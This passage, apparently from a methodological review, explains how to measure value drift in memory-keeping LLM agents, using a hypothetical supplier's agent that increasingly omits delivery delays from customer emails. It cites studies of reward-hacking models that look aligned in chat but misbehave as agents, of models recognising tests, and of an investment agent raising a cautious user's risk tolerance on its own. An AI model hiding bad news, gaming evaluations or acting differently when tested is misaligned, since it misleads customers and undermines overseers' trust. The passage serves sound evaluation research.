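The distances, which combine changes in the choice and the order of stocks, are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the drift to memory because the distance for memory, 0.186, is 49% of the full distance. But when they repeated clean sessions with the hosted models, the distances between repeats were 0.174 to 0.230. Repetition alone could therefore produce a distance like 0.186. Testing whether a distance exceeds zero doesn't help, because a distance can't be negative and any noise makes it positive.

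The noise also weakens Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the two routes overlap. The two separate distances add up to 0.500, which is 0.116 more than the distance with both causes present. They attribute this excess to overlap, but counting the same noise twice could also produce it. A value score largely avoids these problems because noise can move it in either direction.

One conversation shows how memory could cause drift. In the false-data session, the agent recommended two risky stocks to a cautious user. Two steps later it read its own recommendations in its memory, mistook them for a sign that the user was accepting more risk, and raised the recorded risk tolerance from low to moderate.

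The supplier's experimenters can use the same design with a value score. For example, the agent could be given either its day-0 or its day-60 notes and read either a routine inbox or one full of complaints just before the test.

| Inbox | Day-0 notes | Day-60 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Complaints | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The notes lower the score by 0.07 with the routine inbox and by 0.12 with the complaints. The 0.05 difference is an interaction, meaning that the notes do more harm when customers are angry. It combines four scores, so its standard error is about 0.013 with 100 samples per conflict. With 5 samples per conflict, it would be about 0.057, too large to detect the interaction.

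Replayed runs can't capture drift that depends on how people react to the agent, such as drift that occurs when customers stop asking about delays because the agent never mentions them. In the investment study, the users' messages stayed the same whatever the agent advised, even in the clean session.

### When another agent's actions look foreign

The main weakness of a yoked run is that the twin may treat the recorded actions as inconsistent with its own. Suppose the twin drafts an email that leaves out a delay, and the next message thanks it for being honest about the delay. The twin might suspect that it is being tested, or start to imitate the honesty it gets credit for. Either could change its score for reasons unrelated to control. The experiments on inherited drift showed that models differ in how readily they adopt another agent's behavior, so the direction of the error is hard to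 predict.

Schulz cites a related result by Ostrovski and colleagues. They trained a passive agent on exactly the data from which an active agent of the same design had learned a task, and the passive agent failed to learn it. The passive agent was updating its weights, while the supplier's twin only reads, so the result is a warning about yoked language-model agents but not direct evidence about them.

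The experimenters can search the twin's reasoning for remarks about the mismatch, but finding none is only weak evidence that the twin didn't notice it. In the investment study, none of GPT-5.2's 230 reasoning traces with false data questioned the data. Yet in its first recommendation to one cautious user, it kept three of the four stocks it had recommended with correct data, although the false data gave all three risk ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5.

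With an open-weight model, the experimenters can measure how foreign the actions are. They compute

$$F = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the lead's action at step $t$ and $c_t$ is the text the twin had read by then. The less likely the twin was to take the lead's actions, the larger $F$ is. Computing it again with the lead's own context gives a baseline. If the gap between the two grows over the 60 days, the twin is receiving events that fit it less and less.

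Another solution is to give both agents a history of actions that neither chose, as Schulz did with the prewritten answers. The experimenters could write two histories of the same 60 late deliveries. In both, the agent discloses 30 delays and omits 30, and 20 customers cancel. All 20 cancellations follow disclosures in the first history, while in the second, 10 follow disclosures and 10 follow omissions. If agents given the first history then disclose less on the test than agents given the second, the link between disclosure and cancellation is the likely cause, since the histories contain the same actions and the same number of cancellations. But this version can't show whether having made the choices matters, because neither group made them.

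## Fixed tests and behavior on the job

Every experiment so far has ended by giving copies of the agent the same 40 written conflicts. A fixed set of test questions like this is called a probe battery. Because the questions are the same on every test day, a change in the customers' letters can't change the score. But the supplier cares about in-situ behavior, which is what the agent does in its work. An agent could answer all 40 questions as it did on day 0 and still omit delays from its real emails more often.

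This kind of gap has occurred in models whose weights changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

### Wording and the retest floor

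Even with the same questions on every test day, the result can depend on their wording, because an agent may drift on one phrasing of a conflict and not on another. Kaplan therefore wrote six paraphrases of each question, which gave 180 prompts from 30 questions in each of two batteries. Answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree, so the design effect from Tallam's pilot applies here too. If their correlation is $\rho$, the effective number of answers is

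$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{180}{1 + 5\rho},$$

or about 51 when $\rho = 0.5$. Kaplan avoids overcounting by treating the question, and not the paraphrase, as the independent unit. The supplier's experimenters already sample five answers per conflict. They could sample each from a different wording, using the same five wordings on every test day, at no extra cost.

The retest floor is how much a battery's results change between two tests when nothing has happened in between. It matters most for studies that average the sizes of changes and ignore their direction, such as the investment study, which averages distances. With 200 answers per test, sampling noise alone would move the supplier's score by about 0.03 on average.

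Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, measured this floor for eight models. Each model played 100 characters, who filled in a standard 44-item personality questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. The characters then read about a major event in their lives, such as a divorce or a promotion, wrote a reflection on it and filled in the questionnaire again. The average absolute change in a trait was 0.100 to 0.237, depending on the model. With no event between the two questionnaires, it was 0.025 to 0.080.

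Grok 4.3 and Mistral Large 3 moved by similar amounts after events (0.144 and 0.134), but Mistral's shift was about three times its noise floor of 0.042, while Grok's was less than twice its floor of 0.080. *SYMBOLICDRIFT* applied the same comparison to reasoning and found that one line of irrelevant information about the user made four models' reasoning diverge 20% to 80% more than their noise floors.

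Researchers also need to measure the starting score, because an agent may never have had the values its instructions describe. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, more than half of the simulated personas failed to express their assigned values from the start. Comparing their later behavior with the assigned values would have counted this failure as drift.

### Keeping the test out of the agent's memory

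If the supplier's working agent took the battery, it would have answered 2,400 questions about honesty and caution before the final test. Its notes on those questions could make it more candid with real customers, or only more consistent with its earlier answers. A model's questionnaire answers may match its later behavior because the answers and the behavior both reflect something stable in the model, or because the model is following answers that are still in its context. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) separates these two explanations by comparing tests in one shared conversation with tests in separate ones.

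The supplier's experimenters avoid the problem by testing only copies of the agent, a method called snapshot-then-probe. Each question needs its own copy, or the first answer becomes part of the context for the second. The copy's tools also have to be cut off from the real world, because emailing a real customer or editing the shared order records can affect the working agent.

Operators who can't copy their agent, for example because the provider stores its memory, can use parallel forms, which are two sets of different questions meant to measure the same thing. The forms are rarely equally hard. Suppose unchanged agents score 0.80 on form A and 0.77 on form B. If every run gets A on day 0 and B on day 60, the study will report a false drop of 0.03. If half the runs get B first, their scores rise by 0.03 and the two errors cancel in the average. Parallel forms prevent an agent from repeating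 a remembered answer, but it may still remember that someone keeps testing its honesty.

### ContextEcho: 57 real work sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used snapshot-then-probe on transcripts of real work, mostly programming. They studied persona drift, a change in the impersonal manner that developers train into an assistant. For example, a model asked for its favorite programming language may say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but answer "Python" after a long coding session. Ding and colleagues warn against using their scores to certify alignment, but their controls would suit a study of values equally well.

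The material consists of 57 sessions from 29 donors, with 28 to 2,484 user messages each. The researchers cut each transcript at several points, added a question and recorded the model's answer. The full battery has 25 questions, and the main analysis uses the five about coding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap is

$$\Delta = \bar J_{\text{filler}} - \bar J_{\text{real}},$$

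the average grade after length-matched filler minus the average grade after the real history.

In the first experiment, 23 models read the same session of 9,643 agent steps. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of them. The 22 models tested at all 12 points in the session had average gaps between −0.15 and 0.83. But Claude had written the agent's side of the transcript, so most models were reading another model's work and may have picked up its manner. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how models drift over their own sessions.

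The second experiment used all 57 sessions, mainly with Claude Sonnet 5. The result depended heavily on what the real history was compared with.

| What the model read instead of the real history | Difference in grade from the real history |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.684 |
| Length-matched filler | 0.165 |
| Another meaningless text | 0.200 |
| The real history in shuffled order | 0.018, not distinguishable from zero |
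| An unrelated real session | 0.013, not distinguishable from zero |

A study with only a fresh-context control would have reported a shift four times as large as the one measured against filler. The last two rows show that any real work transcript changed the model's manner by about the same amount, so the model did not learn the shift from this session.

#### Early onset

The shift also came early. On the first session, Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at eight points within the first 1,500 steps, with 25 answers per condition at each point. These are the gaps at five of them:

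| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.12 |

For the three models that drifted, each gap has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the small ups and downs mean little. Across the 57 sessions, the gap shrank by 0.041 from the first third of a session to the last. Compaction changed it by only −0.03 on average.

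Steady growth was harder to find in the main tests because the model read a fixed amount of history, around 30,000 characters, so a late snapshot contained no more text than an early one. The researchers repeated the test with complete histories and again found no growth, with a change of 0.01 from start to end. However, the 95% interval ran from −0.17 to 0.18, which does not rule out growth as large as the average gap.

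The supplier's first test after day 0 is on day 5, so an agent that changed within its first 25 messages and then stayed the same would already show the full drop. The experimenters should add a test during the first day so they can tell an immediate reaction to real work from a change that took several days.

#### Checks on the measurement

Both the size and the direction of the shift depended on which model judged the answers. When five judge models graded the answers from all 57 sessions, the average gap ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, with a combined estimate of 0.037. Every judge's grades showed more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

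Ding and colleagues therefore added measures that need no judge. One task asked for a single computer command with no introduction or formatting. In three sessions, four Claude models gave answers typically 1.5 to 10 times as long after the real history as after filler, and broke the format more often. Only Sonnet 4.6 was tested on stricter formats, and the history made no difference when the task specified the exact output. On factual questions such as 7 times 8, 21 of 22 models showed no gap. These results make it unlikely that the whole effect came from the judge's scoring, at least in the older models.

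The researchers also tested the effect of their instruction, given before each question, to set the coding task aside. Removing it raised Sonnet 4.5's average grade after the real history from 0.66 to 0.92, and its grade on the question about a favorite language from 0.30 to 1.20. The gap between the two conditions was still 1.18 when the instruction was removed from both, so the instruction had not created the gap.

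Small samples gave misleading results twice. In a pilot with five answers per condition, Haiku 4.5 seemed to drift at step 1, with a gap of 0.60. With 25 answers, the gap was 0.24 and not distinguishable from zero. DeepSeek V3's gap was −1.00 with five answers and 0.44 with 125, although the second run also used a different provider.

#### A reset and its placebo

Ding and colleagues then tried to reverse the shift by inserting a short exchange that reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences and showed it an example of a terse answer. As a placebo, they inserted exchanges in the same format on unrelated topics, such as converting kilometers to meters.

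| Inserted before the question (Sonnet 5, ten sessions) | Average grade, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo exchanges, three versions | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| Reminder and example | 2.91 |
| The same instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and nearly half of the improvement, so any short, orderly exchange can account for part of the reset. On four tasks with strict output formats, the placebo did almost as well as the reminder (89.4% correct with the placebo, 90.2% with the reminder and 82.1% with neither).

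The rest of the improvement is hard to interpret because the reminder contains the answer that the judge rewards. A model told that it has no preferences will probably say so, however the history has affected it. The supplier would face the same problem if it reminded its agent to be honest about delays just before the test. A higher score would show that the agent can follow a reminder, which is useful to know, but not that it had returned to its day-0 state.

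### Do questionnaire answers predict behavior?

Questionnaires are easy to run and repeat, but a model's description of itself may not reveal much about how it behaves. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire around habits that language models actually have, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered the 300 items 30 times, and the answers were consistent and fell into five reliable traits. But they barely matched how 151 people rated the same models' open-ended responses, with an average correlation of 0.09 and an interval that included zero. Wordiness was the only partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

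Papers disagree about the cause. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points to the transparency of the items, since a model can often see which trait a question is about. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* asks whether the kind of questionnaire is at fault. Even in people, broad personality traits predict specific actions only weakly, while measures from the Theory of Planned Behavior, a finer-grained framework, correlate with behavior at about 0.47. Contreras's result is evidence that borrowing human traits isn't the only problem, but it doesn't show whether narrower questions would do better.

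For a drift study, it matters more whether a change in the answers predicts a change in behavior. Wang and colleagues tested this by also having their characters make ten decisions in concrete scenarios, using counterbalanced parallel forms. Across the eight models, the correlation between changes in questionnaire answers and changes in decisions ranged from 0.003 to 0.105. Even at the highest value, one explains about 1% of the variation in the other. Ten decisions are a coarse measure, and noise in them lowers the correlation, so the true link may be stronger. But the changes in answers were well above the retest floor and mostly kept their direction when the researchers reworded the event. A change in answers can therefore be repeatable and still have little to do with what the agent chooses.

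The supplier tests the agent by having it make choices instead of describe itself, which avoids part of this problem. But making a choice in a written scenario is still different from writing an email to a customer who might cancel.

### When the agent recognizes the test

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The probability that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

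These figures show how well models can recognize a test when asked. They don't show that models consider the question unprompted or act differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models also differs between test prompts and real ones, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues, based on 37 open models, that different benchmarks measure different aspects of the ability. Kaplan cites a study by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In Kaplan's own experiments, answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others.

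Recognition can still distort a drift score in two ways. Suppose an agent treats a question as a test with probability $r$, and chooses the honest option with probability $T$ if it does and $J$ if it believes the situation is real. Its score is

$$V = rT + (1 - r)J.$$

With $r = 0.5$, $T = 0.90$ and $J = 0.70$, the score is 0.80. If the agent's behavior on the job, $J$, then falls by 0.10, the score falls by only 0.05. If $r = 1$, the score doesn't fall at all. The score may also rise while the agent behaves as before in both kinds of situation. For example, if 60 days of real letters have made invented ones easier to spot, $r$ may rise from 0.5 to 0.7, which raises the score to 0.84.

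The experimenters can reduce $r$ by building the conflicts from real emails and delivering them through the copy's normal inbox. They can then ask another model to distinguish transcripts of these tests from those of ordinary work. The same model should have produced both sets, because in Li and colleagues' study, differences in which model wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed.

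The battery also has to run with the same settings as the job. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. When the models reasoned before answering, those trained on three-quarters harmful advice showed no visible difference from those trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same models drifted steadily further as the harmful share grew. Kaplan changed the weights of a small model, so the effect may not occur in an agent that changes only by accumulating notes. But if the supplier's agent writes routine emails with reasoning off, a battery run with reasoning on could miss a change that customers see.

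### Scoring the work itself

One way to avoid artificial questions is to score what the agent produces. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* did this with three coding agents. An instruction file told the agent which of two values to favor. For example, it might tell the agent to write passwords directly into the code for convenience, even though this is less secure. Each run had 12 programming tasks, and every condition had ten runs. In half the conditions, comments in the code argued for the opposite value. Each of these had a paired baseline with the same instruction and no such comments. A program computed the main score by searching the finished code for set patterns, without using a judge model.

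When comments pushed GPT-5 mini toward security, it increasingly violated its instruction to favor convenience. But its violations also rose in the baseline, as did those of Grok Code Fast 1, so the comments can't explain the whole increase. A separate judge that looked for deliberate violations did not confirm the ones in the baseline, and the researchers suspect that the models failed for lack of ability. Their scoring can't settle this, because it counts any code without the password as a violation, whether the agent forgot the instruction or rejected it.

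The researchers also put the 12 tasks in a new random order for each run, so on average hard tasks came early as often as late. An increase over time therefore did not simply reflect harder tasks. The supplier cannot shuffle its customers' orders across 60 days, and the situations it handles will change, perhaps because a shortage makes delays longer and customers angrier.

### The swap design

Suppose the agent made the honest or cautious choice in 80% of the conflicts in its real work at the start, and in 71% at the end. To find out how much of this fall comes from changes in the work, the experimenters save the complete input for 40 real conflicts from each period. On day 60, they give both sets to copies of the agent with its day-0 notes and to copies with its day-60 notes. They interleave the runs and take 100 samples per conflict.

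| | Day-0 situations | Day-60 situations |
|---|---|---|
| Day-0 agent | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Day-60 agent | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The raw fall of 0.09 splits into three parts:

- **Situation:** $0.80 - 0.74 = 0.06$. The unchanged agent also does worse on the later work.
- **Agent:** $0.80 - 0.78 = 0.02$. The notes lower the score on the early work.
- **Interaction:** $(0.78 - 0.71) - (0.80 - 0.74) = 0.01$. The later work lowers the day-60 agent's score slightly more than the day-0 agent's.

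Two-thirds of the fall would have happened without any drift. A supplier that looked only at the agent's emails would have overestimated the drift several times over.

The interaction has a standard error of about 0.013, so it could easily be zero. The agent effect of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.009. Averaging the differences in both columns, 0.02 and 0.03, gives a more precise estimate of 0.025, with a standard error of 0.007. This is clear evidence that these notes lowered the score, though the drop is only half of the 0.05 that the supplier decided would matter.

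The situation effect is less certain than it looks because the two columns contain different conflicts. If half the conflicts in each set score 0.95 and half score 0.65, as in the first section's example, chance in which 40 conflicts the experimenters saved adds an error of about 0.034. The agent effect is mostly free of this error because both agents face the same conflicts.

The swap has to give each agent a fair chance to understand the other's situations. The day-0 agent needs the order records of customers it has never dealt with. The day-60 agent may have an unfair advantage, since its notes can contain the early cases and how they ended. To prevent this, the experimenters can use early cases that a human colleague handled, or change the names and details.

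The situation effect can also include the results of earlier drift. If the agent's evasive emails made customers suspicious, the day-60 letters are harder partly because of how the agent behaved, and the day-0 agent faces the same difficulty when it reads them. Experimenters can check for this by saving conflicts from customers who never dealt with the agent and repeating the swap with those.

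## Replicate runs, variance and statistical power

The swap design gave clear evidence that 60 days of notes had lowered the supplier's score by about 0.025. But all the notes came from one run, so part or all of the fall may be chance divergence. A claim about agents of this design in general needs several runs.

### Why a thousand answers can count as ninety

Suppose the experimenters collect 1,000 answers from one run on day 60. Every answer comes from an agent with the same notes, so if those notes happen to make it evasive, all 1,000 answers reflect that accident. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike answers from the same run are:

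$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the runs' true scores and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of single answers within a run. Let the true scores of many such runs average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The between-run variance is then 0.0016. The total variance of a two-option answer is $0.80 \times 0.20 = 0.16$, so the ICC is 0.01.

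An ICC of 0.01 looks negligible, but each answer shares its error with 999 others. The design effect, which is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average, is

$$1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC} = 1 + 999 \times 0.01 \approx 11,$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per run. For a claim about agents of this design, the 1,000 answers are therefore worth about 91 independent ones. Even unlimited answers from one run could never be worth more than 100. The same 1,000 answers spread over ten runs would be worth about 500.

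Counting all 1,000 as independent is called pseudoreplication, a term from a 1984 paper by the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert. Software can't estimate the variance between runs from a single run, but it can correct the standard error when there are several. For example, *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, calculates clustered standard errors for repeated samples.

However, one run is enough for some questions. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied agents with frozen weights that improve by rewriting their own prompts, skills or memories. They split the variance of a score into $\sigma^2$, the noise in evaluating one finished agent, and $\tau^2$, the variance in true quality between runs of the same method. Both matter when judging the method, but only $\sigma^2$ matters for a particular agent. If the supplier wants to know only whether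 its own agent has changed, it can therefore take many answers from that agent instead of repeating the run.

In 1,030 runs, Zeng and colleagues found that $\tau$ ranged from 0 to 12.3 percentage points, depending on the method, model and benchmark. Researchers usually ignore this variation. Only 6 of the 171 published results that Zeng and colleagues surveyed were averages over more than one run.

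### Runs, items, wordings and samples

An arm is a group of runs under the same condition. Suppose an arm has $R$ runs and each test has $I$ conflicts, with $W$ wordings per conflict and $K$ sampled answers per wording. The variance of the arm's average change is then roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{word}}}{IW} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{sample}}}{RIWK}.$$

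The first three variances describe how much the true change differs between runs, between conflicts, and between wordings of the same conflict. The last is the variance of a single answer, doubled because a change is the difference between two scores. More samples shrink only the last term, while more runs shrink the first and last terms but not the middle two, because every run uses the same questions.

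The middle terms matter only for claims that go beyond the questions in the test. Suppose drift lowers the score by 0.20 on a quarter of all value conflicts and has no effect on the rest. The average fall is 0.05, but a different set of 40 conflicts could contain more or fewer of the affected conflicts. This adds a standard error of about 0.014, which more runs cannot reduce.

A pilot study can show which source of variance is largest. In Kaplan's study of fine-tuned models, the scoring model contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness. More questions would therefore have improved precision more than a better scorer. Scoring was easy in this study because the model only sorted answers into a few categories, and it chose the same category 98.5% of the time when it scored an answer again. Judges that grade free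 text can be much noisier, as the first section showed. Kaplan's readings of the unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is a good reason to run both arms on the same servers.

For agents with a growing memory, the order of events may cause more variation between runs than random sampling does. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that learns when an agent should consult its memory. They ran a set of household tasks five times and attributed a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points to task order and 1.1 to the model's sampling, which makes task order responsible for nearly three-quarters of the combined variance. Five repetitions are too few to estimate the split precisely, but the result suggests that giving both arms of an experiment the same sequence of events could remove much of the noise.

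### What temperature zero and fixed seeds remove

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so identical runs should in theory produce identical results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* with three coding models in two agent programs. They ran each configuration ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. For each configuration, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs, and temperature zero did not reduce the spread. One model at temperature zero solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run.

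The small arithmetic differences mentioned in the first section can change what an agent does. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Each task started from scratch, so these differences could not carry over to the next task, as they can in an agent that keeps notes.

Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the experiment measures. One of the models solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature of 1.0 but 20.4% at zero. If the supplier's agent answers customers at temperature 1.0, tests at zero measure a different configuration from the one customers use.

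A fixed seed makes the program repeat the same sequence of random draws. Unlike a lower temperature, it leaves the expected score unchanged, but Wang calls both methods brittle because they work only with exactly the same model. A small change in the input has an effect similar to changing the model, because if one email contains an extra word, the same draws can select different words in the reply.

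Even if runs were perfectly repeatable, twenty runs with the same seed and the same events would be twenty copies of one history, and their agreement would be no evidence of how a different history might have turned out. The experimenters should give every run a different seed and record the seeds so that they can investigate an odd run.

### How many runs a study needs

Let $s^2$ be the variance of the measured change from one run to another. The average change in an arm of $N$ runs has variance $s^2/N$, so the difference between two arms has a standard error of $\sqrt{2s^2/N}$. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the experimenters report a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a true difference $\Delta$ to pass this threshold 80% of the time, it has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it:

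$$\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{2s^2/N}.$$

Solving for $N$ gives the number of runs per arm:

$$N = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\, s^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a false-alarm rate of $\alpha = 0.05$ and $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.84 for a power of 80%.

Suppose the supplier compares agents that keep all their notes with agents whose notes about cancelled orders it deletes every night. The true change varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.04, which contributes 0.0016 to $s^2$. Each score has a sampling variance of at most 0.0008, and a change involves two scores, so sampling contributes another 0.0016. To detect a difference of 0.05, the study needs

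$$N = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times 0.0032}{0.05^2} \approx 20.1,$$

or 21 runs per arm. With five runs per arm, the power would be below 30%.

Taking four times as many samples at each test cuts the requirement only to 13 runs, and unlimited samples would cut it to 11. The 13-run design uses about two and a half times as many answers in total, which may be worthwhile if a 60-day run costs far more than a few hundred test answers. These figures assume $s$ is known. A t test, which estimates $s$, needs about one more run per arm.

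The 21 runs are enough for a claim about these 40 conflicts. If drift affects a quarter of all conflicts, as in the earlier example, the power for a claim about value conflicts in general is only about 60%. Testing more conflicts would raise the power.

The smallest detectable change also depends on the starting score, because scores near 0% or 100% vary less. With Kaplan's 30 questions, it was about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, and about 6.5 to 11 points for models that did so about 85% and 63% of the time.

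Zeng and colleagues applied the same formula to their measured variances. Published papers typically claim a lead of 3.4 points over the strongest competing method. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 5 runs per method on the least noisy of the team's four benchmarks and 23 on the noisiest. With one run per method on the noisiest benchmark, researchers would identify the best of four methods only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These benchmarks measure ability, and value scores may vary by a different amount.

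The supplier therefore needs its own estimate of $s$, and a small pilot gives a poor one. If five pilot runs produce an estimate of 0.057, the value assumed above, the 95% confidence interval for the required number of runs is 8 to 166 per arm. With 20 pilot runs, the interval is 12 to 43. It is safer to plan for a number of runs near the top of the interval, or to set rules in advance for adding runs.

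### Pairing and repeated checks

A paired comparison removes variation that both sides share. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of the problems, and the analysis ignores that both answered the same ones, their scores have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Pairing the answers by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points. Also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. A drift study that reuses its questions can get the same benefit by analyzing the change on each conflict separately.

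The experimenters can also pair the runs by giving one agent in each arm the same customers, delays and messages in the same order, as in paired replay. If the true changes of the two agents then have a correlation of 0.5, the study needs 16 pairs instead of 21 runs per arm. With no correlation, it still needs 21. The analysis has to use the pairing by computing one difference per pair.

Subtracting each run's own day-0 score is another form of pairing, but it can add noise. It helps when agents start from different levels, for example because they work for different companies. The supplier's runs all start from identical copies, so any difference between their day-0 scores is sampling noise. Comparing the two arms' day-60 scores directly avoids adding that noise and lowers the required number of runs to 16 per arm.

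Comparison with the day-0 reference requires the fewest runs. The reference has no history, so it cannot diverge by chance and needs no 60-day runs of its own. If the experimenters take 200 new reference answers for each working run, 11 runs in total are enough to detect an average fall of 0.05, or about 13 with a t test. This comparison can show whether accumulated notes lower the score, but not whether a different way of keeping notes would do better.

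Repeated checks help because 13 scores locate a trend better than two. The usual analysis is a random-slope model, which gives each run its own starting level and its own rate of change:

$$Y_{rt} = (\mu + u_r) + (\delta + b_r)\,t + \varepsilon_{rt}.$$

Here $Y_{rt}$ is the score of run $r$ on day $t$, $\mu$ is the average starting score and $\delta$ is the average daily change. $u_r$ and $b_r$ are the run's deviations from those averages, and $\varepsilon_{rt}$ is sampling noise. With tests every five days, the sampling variance of the estimated 60-day change falls from 0.0016 to about 0.0006, but the between-run variance stays at 0.0016.

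| Design, with two arms | Variance per run | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 samples per conflict, tests on days 0 and 60 | 0.0032 | 21 |
| The same, comparing day-60 scores only | 0.0024 | 16 |
| The same as the first row, in pairs with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.0024 (effective) | 16 |
| 5 samples, 13 tests, straight-line change | 0.0022 | 15 |
| 20 samples, tests on days 0 and 60 | 0.0020 | 13 |
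| Unlimited samples | 0.0016 | 11 |

Leaving out the random slope, $b_r$, is a serious mistake because the model then assumes that all runs in an arm change at the same rate. It treats the 13 scores of a run that happens to decline as 13 independent pieces of evidence for average drift. In the supplier's example, if chance divergence builds up steadily, this analysis would detect drift in about a quarter of studies where the average change is zero.

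The gain also depends on scores changing at a steady rate. In the study of 57 work sessions, three models changed within their first 25 steps and then stayed roughly level. Suppose the supplier's agents lose 0.05 by day 5 and nothing afterward. A line fitted through all 13 scores would put the 60-day fall at only 0.02. If a plot of the scores showed this pattern, the experimenters could instead compare the average of the later tests with the day-0 score. They should specify this alternative before the study begins, so that they don't choose whichever analysis finds drift.

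### The Social Interaction experiments

Agents that talk to each other share a history, so several agents can count statistically as one run. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) accounted for this when analyzing their experiments in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. In each run, eight copies of Qwen3-122B considered how to divide a budget, in a scenario about either a community grant or retraining a company's workforce. In the main condition, each copy received one of two private briefs that argued for different priorities, then discussed the budget for 30 rounds with copies that had the same brief.

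Each copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and after each run. The run's drift score was the sum of the absolute changes in five traits, averaged over the eight copies.

| Condition | Runs per scenario | Drift, grant | Drift, workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs and discussion | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Discussion without briefs | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| Briefs and the same number of writing steps, alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
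| Briefs only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Neither | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

In another condition, all the copies had the same brief and could talk to any of the others. Because this condition changed two things at once, Zheng and colleagues use it only descriptively.

In the main comparison, between the first and fourth rows, discussion raised drift by 0.917 in one scenario and 0.912 in the other. Each increase is about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale, or about one standard deviation of the differences between individual copies.

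The significance test compared the observed difference with the differences produced by all 1,287 ways of labeling eight of the 13 run averages "discussion" and five "briefs only". In the grant scenario, all eight discussion runs had drifted more than any of the other five, so only the true labeling gave a difference that large, and $p = 1/1287$, or 0.0008. In the workforce scenario, $p$ was 0.0039.

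With three runs per arm, a two-sided permutation test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and swapping the group labels gives a difference of the same size in the opposite direction, so the smallest possible $p$ is $2/20 = 0.10$. With four runs per arm, it is $2/70$, or about 0.03.

Zheng and colleagues turned off a component that sorts conversations into structured memories. In the grant scenario, the three runs with discussion drifted by 2.00, 2.25 and 3.19, and the three runs without briefs or discussion drifted by 0.94, 0.69 and 0.69. The exact test gives $p = 0.10$, the lowest two-sided value possible with three runs per condition. An analysis that treats the 48 copies as independent gives $p = 0.00000006$. A t test on the six run averages gives about 0.01, but it assumes the averages are normally distributed, and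 six values are too few to check that. They present the result as exploratory.

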